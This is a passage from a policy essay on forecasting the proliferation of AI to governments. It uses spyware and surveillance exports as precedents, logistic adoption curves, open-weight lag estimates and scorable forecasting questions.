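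Much of the vendors' funding is private. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) found 31 American investors in the spyware market, up from 11 in the previous edition. Its full dataset covers 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries, so not all the entries are vendors.

States helped in other ways. Feldstein and Kot cite a study finding that 80% of the founders of Israel's cyber companies had served in military intelligence units. *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation*, a paper from the British think tank RUSI, examines how governments can also help by not intervening. Between 2015 and 2017, EU countries approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology and rejected only 14, but in 2019 they granted 44 licences and refused 81. A forecaster who looked only for loans would miss this support. The same could happen with AI,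 where chip licences may matter more than credit.

The prediction about vendor dependence also fails. Spyware relies on flaws in phone software, and when Apple or Google fixes one, the customer needs the vendor to find another. Vendors also sell training and technical support. Buyers therefore still depend on vendors, even though spyware needs no street equipment. Paid AI services resemble spyware in this respect, but open-weight models don't, because they keep the capabilities they had at release.

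Because buyers depend on vendors, a vendor or its government can restrict use after the sale. Israel allowed Estonia to buy Pegasus but later barred it from using the spyware against Russian targets. In February 2025, Courthouse News carried reports that the Israeli vendor Paragon had cut off Italy after people used the company's spyware to target journalists and activists. Italy's government denied spying on its citizens. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports that Italy later turned down Paragon's offer to help investigate one journalist's case, to avoid exposing its intelligence activities to the company. A government that sends its work to a foreign AI service also has to consider the risk of exposing its activities to the provider.

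The inventory supports two of the patterns that should carry over. Production was concentrated, since 56 of the 74 governments (76%) bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Buyers could also replace a supplier. Fifty of the governments had been customers of Hacking Team or the German company FinFisher, both of which later collapsed or shrank. At least 26 of those 50 also bought from NSO, Cytrox, Candiru or Quadream. Not all of these were replacements, as some governments used several vendors at once. Egyptian operators, for example, put both NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on one opposition politician's phone.

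Purchases were also hard to detect. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers and brokers in Mexico alone, some of which seem to have used misleading contracts to hide both the product and NSO's role. They found these companies through leaks, official disclosures and detailed research into the people involved. AI purchases could realistically be undercounted too, especially when a government buys through a local reseller.

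Hacking tools that spread beyond their original users became less useful as companies fixed the flaws they relied on. The iPhone tools that Google tracked worked only on software released up to December 2023, so owners could protect themselves by updating their phones. An open-weight model is less likely to become obsolete this way, because it can search for new flaws as well as exploit old ones. But defenders with newer models may find and fix those flaws first. Forecasts about hacking should therefore count the countries that have a capability separately from those that can still use it against well-defended targets.

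### Can the analogy support any forecast?

A sceptic could object that a comparison with nine features can justify almost any forecast. Someone could cite the same table to predict that AI will spread quickly, because copying it costs little, or slowly, because it requires chips and skilled staff.

The choice of precedent can bias a forecast even more. In 2020, Feldstein divided digital repression into six techniques and concluded that China had an outsized influence on the spread of only one, surveillance. China had no discernible role in the spread of internet shutdowns, which governments ordered by themselves. A forecaster who chose shutdowns as the precedent for AI would conclude that foreign suppliers hardly matter.

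This objection is a good reason not to transfer numbers to AI. The growth rate of 0.4 a year came from governments buying police platforms, and nothing in the comparison justifies using it there. The objection is weaker against predictions that rest on a stated cause and could turn out to be wrong. The spyware test contradicted two such predictions, about speed and vendor dependence, so the method doesn't just confirm what the forecaster already believes.

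But explaining a failure afterwards is easy, so the idea that spyware spread slowly because vendors controlled the copies deserves more trust if it also correctly predicts something new. For AI, it implies that the number of governments with a dangerous hacking capability will rise slowly while only closed models have that capability, then jump when an open-weight model matches them. If the number rises at the same pace before and after the open release, the explanation is probably wrong.

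Spyware is also only a partly independent test. Some countries, such as Uganda and Saudi Arabia, bought both spyware and Huawei's safe city systems, and Feldstein worked on inventories of both technologies. Any habits of those buyers, or gaps in the reporting, could affect both datasets. A pattern that appears in both is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated technologies.

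### Could AI agents supply the missing skill?

The gap between acquiring a system and using it effectively might also close faster with AI than it did with surveillance technology, because an AI agent can do some of the skilled work for its user, while a camera can't repair itself or train its operator. If so, forecasts based on the record of idle police networks would place effective AI use too late.

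Hacking is the best evidence for this objection. AISI graded its 70 short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2's four-month lag was about the same at all four levels. This suggests that the skill comes with the weights, although only eight of the tasks were at the highest level. In 2018 Ugandan police needed help from Huawei's engineers to get into an opposition leader's messages, but a government in the same position may soon be able to use a model instead.

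Longer attacks are still difficult for AI models. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of 32, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Kimi K3 has since finished the same attack, so this limit is already weakening. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI against known flaws in old systems at scale by 2028. That forecast covers attackers in general and doesn't show how much governments with few experts will gain.

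Agents will help less where skill wasn't the main obstacle. Suppose police take 100 days to bring a case to court, with 20 spent extracting evidence from a phone and 80 on warrants, interviews and waiting for a court date. An agent that did the technical work in one day would shorten the whole process to 81 days. An intelligence service that only wants to read an opponent's messages might need the same 20 days of technical work but only two days of paperwork. The agent would cut its total from 22 days to three.

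Forecasters should therefore assume a shorter delay between access and effective use for work done entirely on computers, such as hacking or searching intercepted messages. Agents may also help a small ministry set up and run its own open-weight model, which would reduce its need for outside engineers. Forecasters should assume a delay closer to the one seen with surveillance technology where the work depends on courts, physical repairs or officials who have to change how they do their jobs.

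## How can the evidence be turned into a forecast?

Nobody can check a forecast that "AI will proliferate by 2032" unless it specifies who will have what. It helps to ask three separate questions: when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best, how many governments will run such a model in a working system, and how many countries will train a frontier model of their own.

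The surveillance data are mainly useful for forecasting government adoption. A ministry that wants its own AI system has to find money, staff and political approval, much as a police force did for its cameras. The data can't help forecast when a frontier model will be available to download, because camera networks can't be downloaded. They offer only a loose parallel for training such a model, since companies in 36 countries could export surveillance AI without a cluster of 100,000 chips.

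### The download date

If a closed model is released on 1 December 2026 and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download an equivalent between April and July 2027. The lag measured on private tests is eight to ten months, which would put the date between August and October 2027.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has been fairly steady. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, though it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These figures are useful for forecasting only if developers keep publishing weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government is deciding how far to let these releases continue.

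In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers models with restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a tiered system in which developers release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

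There are also signs that open releases will continue. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the ministry proposed the controls. People's Daily, the ruling party's newspaper, then celebrated the release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). According to a Tech Policy Press article, fear of dissidents is unlikely to lead to a clampdown, because China already controls online speech through identity checks and surveillance. Hacking is a more plausible trigger, since the ministry says it wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

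A reasonable forecast is an 85% chance that an open-weight model will match the general ability of the December 2026 frontier by the end of 2027. For hacking ability, 70% seems more appropriate. Both figures are judgements, but the forecast for general ability allows more time than the longest measured lag. Amazon could also still supply an open-weight model if Chinese companies stopped releasing them.

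### The number of governments

For this forecast, a government counts as having the capability if a national agency runs a sufficiently strong open-weight model on servers it controls and the agency's staff routinely use the model. A subscription, a signed memorandum or a pilot does not count.

The logistic curve from the surveillance example gives the number of such governments *t* years after the weights come out:

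N(t) = 150 / (1 + 74·e^(−rt))

The curve, 150/(1 + 74e^(−rt)), assumes that the number of governments starts at 2 and levels off at 150. With the growth rate estimated for police platforms, r = 0.4, it gives about 14 governments after five years. With r = 0.8 it gives about 64, and with r = 1.2 about 127.

If the weights come out in mid-2027, these are forecasts for mid-2032. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the same target date.

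| Change | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 64 | 127 |
| Weights come out three months later | 12 | 56 | 120 |
| Weights come out a year later | 9 | 37 | 93 |
| 1 government at the start | 7 | 40 | 110 |
| 5 governments at the start | 30 | 98 | 140 |
| Ceiling of 100 | 13 | 53 | 89 |
| Ceiling of 195 | 14 | 70 | 157 |

A three-month delay lowers the slowest forecast by about a tenth, while tripling the growth rate r raises it ninefold. Whether the lag is four months or seven therefore matters little for this question, although much of the measurement effort has gone into it. A Chinese decision to hold back open releases for a year would matter more, but still less than the difference between the growth rates.

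The starting number deserves more attention than it usually gets, because in the slowest case, starting with 5 governments instead of 1 raises the forecast more than fourfold. A government that runs an older open-weight model already has the servers, engineers and security approvals, so it might need only weeks to test and install a better one. If ten governments are in that position in mid-2027, the slowest curve reaches 52 in 2032 instead of 14. Nobody has published a count of these governments, and making one would probably improve the forecast more than another estimate of the lag.

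### Choosing the growth rate

The best reason to expect a higher r for AI than for police platforms is that AI is getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price was falling 13-fold a year. Its estimates for a fixed level of performance range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

However, computing is only part of what a government pays for. Suppose a ministry's system costs $5 million a year, with $3 million for computing and $2 million for engineers, security and training. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing cuts the total to about $2.2 million. Another 13-fold fall saves only about $0.2 million more, because nearly all of the remaining cost is for engineers, security and training. Falling prices should therefore lead many governments to adopt early on, but they can't keep raising the growth rate indefinitely.

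Fear of losing access could also raise r. An article in Lawfare argues that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models damaged trust in American suppliers, and that this trust will be hard to rebuild even though Washington reversed the order. Sakana, a Japanese developer, now advertises a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir has urged customers to use open-weight models. Both companies have a commercial interest in this message, so their advertising is weak evidence that governments are switching.

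Download figures are also weak evidence about governments. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models. That is more than one for every person on Earth, so a large share must be repeat or automated downloads.

There are also reasons to keep r low. Another Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telecoms markets, and points out that the weights are useless without the technology around them. Commercial spyware is also software, yet the number of countries buying it has recently grown at a rate of only 0.14 to 0.31 a year.

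Mobile networks provide a check on the middle of the range. A curve that starts at 2 and levels off at 150 takes ln(74)/r, or about 4.3/r, years to reach half its ceiling. Fink and colleagues found an average lag of 7 years for 3G, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and 2 years for 4G, which corresponds to about 2.2. Police platforms spread more slowly than 4G, and government AI systems probably will too, because both depend on public budgets. The 3G rate is therefore a more plausible central estimate.

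Suppose, then, that a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be above or below 0.6, with a 10% chance that it is below 0.3 and a 10% chance that it is above 1.2. A higher r always means more governments, so each percentile for r converts directly into a percentile for the count:

| Percentile | r | Governments after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.3 | 9 |
| 50th | 0.6 | 32 |
| 90th | 1.2 | 127 |

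The 80% range is therefore 9 to 127. This is already wide, but it should be wider, because the calculation treats the starting number, the ceiling and the release date as known. Asking several people for their own percentiles would make the range less dependent on one person's judgement. Epoch AI did this with 13 of its staff for the forecast of large AI models discussed below. For government systems, the best people to ask would be officials who have bought one.

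### The number of countries that train frontier models

It is more useful to forecast how many countries will have a developer near the frontier in a given future year than how many could train a model as good as today's best. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training to any given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million by the end of 2031. Dozens of countries could afford that, but few would have much reason to do it if they had been able to download an equivalent model since 2027.

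In May 2026, only the United States and China had companies within about a year of the top score. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that training requires) gives an idea of how quickly other countries follow. Of the 33 models on the list, which runs to mid-2025, 26 are from developers based in the United States, four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia.

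The threshold is about half the computing used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A little over two years later, companies in four countries had trained models on that scale. By then xAI had used more than 20 times as much computing to train Grok-3 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so the French and Saudi companies had reached the 2023 frontier but were still far from the new one.

There are more producers by a broader measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. But a model can be notable because researchers cite it often, so the list is a guide to where AI research is strong rather than to who can compete at the frontier.

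The cost of keeping up will probably exclude most of these places. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest training run will cost $200 billion in 2030 if past trends continue, and $30 billion if investment stalls. Even the lower figure is several times the price of a 100,000-chip cluster in 2026. The most likely number of countries at the end of 2031 is therefore two, and more than four would be surprising. A third country would probably need Gulf money, or a French or South Korean company would have to find a much cheaper way to train.

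### How earlier forecasts have fared

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It combined projections of spending, chip performance and the number of models into three scenarios. The median scenario had 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The conservative scenario had about 10 by 2027, and the aggressive scenario had about 80.

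This forecast is hard to check because the leading companies have stopped publishing the necessary figures. Epoch AI has estimated more than 10²⁶ FLOP for at least three models (Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4), but it lists no training compute for most of the closed models released in 2026. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in Epoch's overview more than a year later, so either growth slowed or the larger runs are secret.

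Some slowdown is plausible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5's disappointing reception in early 2025 strengthened doubts about ever-larger training runs, but argues that the race to scale up isn't over. Epoch warned that its forecast assumed familiar training methods and did not model a shift towards using more computing power when models answer questions. Stanford HAI found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, while Epoch's median scenario assumed growth of 18% a year. Late additions to the database could close some of that gap.

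Even an accurate count of large training runs could be a poor guide to proliferation. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one 86th of its speculative estimate for Grok 4. Moonshot released the model less than seven months after Grok 4, and it scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index (148.2 against 147.4), though the difference is well within the margin of error. A count of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or even 10²⁵, would include Grok 4 but exclude Kimi K2.5, whose open weights made about the same capability available to everyone.

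Scharre was right on two broad predictions, that a few rich companies would dominate the frontier and that capabilities would spread quickly behind them. He also projected training runs with 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much. According to Epoch, the compute used in the largest runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that rate from Grok 4, it would pass 1,000 times GPT-4's around the end of 2027, so this projection could still come true.

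The projection most relevant to proliferation underestimated how fast capabilities would spread. Scharre expected developers without access to the newest chips to trail the frontier by two to three years, but Chinese open-weight models trailed by months in 2026. This was only a partial test of the projection, which assumed that export controls would be as effective as possible, because Chinese companies have rented restricted chips abroad. Cheung and Wang also report that leading Chinese AI founders think their country is roughly two years behind because it lacks computing power. Still, a forecast of when capabilities would become downloadable based on Scharre's figure would have been late by a year or more.

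### Signs that should change the forecast

| Sign | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|
| China's final export rules require a security review before developers publish frontier weights | Move the download date back, especially for hacking |
| Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek sells its best model for six months without publishing the weights | Move the download date back |
| The United States again cuts foreigners off from its best models | Raise r for governments |
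| Several governments go from a tender to routine use within a year | Raise r |
| Government clusters sit idle, or projects remain pilots after two years | Lower r |
| A company outside the United States and China trains its own model to within a year of the frontier | Raise the number of producer countries |

The most direct evidence about r will be repeated counts of governments. Two counts are enough for an estimate:

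r = ln[ (N₂/(K − N₂)) / (N₁/(K − N₁)) ] / years between counts

Suppose researchers find 4 governments in mid-2028 and 10 in mid-2029. With a ceiling (K) of 150, r is 0.96. The estimate would barely change if they found only half of these governments each time, since counts of 2 and 5 give 0.94. But if they found half the first time and all of them the second, the counts would be 2 and 10, and r would seem to be 1.67. Researchers should therefore use the same search method every time, even if they later think of a better one.

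Such counts could be informative fairly soon. Two years after the weights come out, the curves with r at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 reach 4, 9 and 19 governments respectively. With a careful survey in mid-2029, forecasters could probably distinguish the slowest curve from the fastest, three years before the forecast falls due.

### Questions that can be scored

A scorable question needs a date, a threshold and a source that will settle the answer. These three do not depend on companies disclosing how they trained their models:

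1. **Will an open-weight model match the December 2026 frontier by 31 December 2027?** The answer is yes if a model whose weights anyone can download by that date scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best closed model on sale on 5 December 2026. Both scores should come from the index as it stands on 31 January 2028, because Epoch recalculates it. Forecast: 85%.
2. **Will public documents show at least 10 national governments running such a model by 31 December 2029?** Each government needs a contract, audit or official report showing that an agency controls the servers and that at least 100 staff use the model every month. Forecast: 30%.
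3. **How many countries will have a frontier developer on 31 December 2029?** A country counts if a company with its headquarters there has trained a model from scratch that scores within 14 points of the top of the same index. Forecast: 5% for one country, 55% for two, 25% for three and 15% for four or more.

The 30% forecast comes from the range for r. If r follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the percentiles above, and the weights come out in mid-2027, there is a 42% chance that at least 10 governments will meet the definition by the end of 2029. If only half of the qualifying governments appear in documents, 20 would have to qualify for 10 to be counted, and the chance falls to 19%. The forecast is between these two figures because the starting number could easily be higher than 2.

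The Brier score is a simple way to grade the yes-or-no forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 85% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who can't beat that over many questions has added nothing. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but forecasters could ask the same ones every year about each new frontier.
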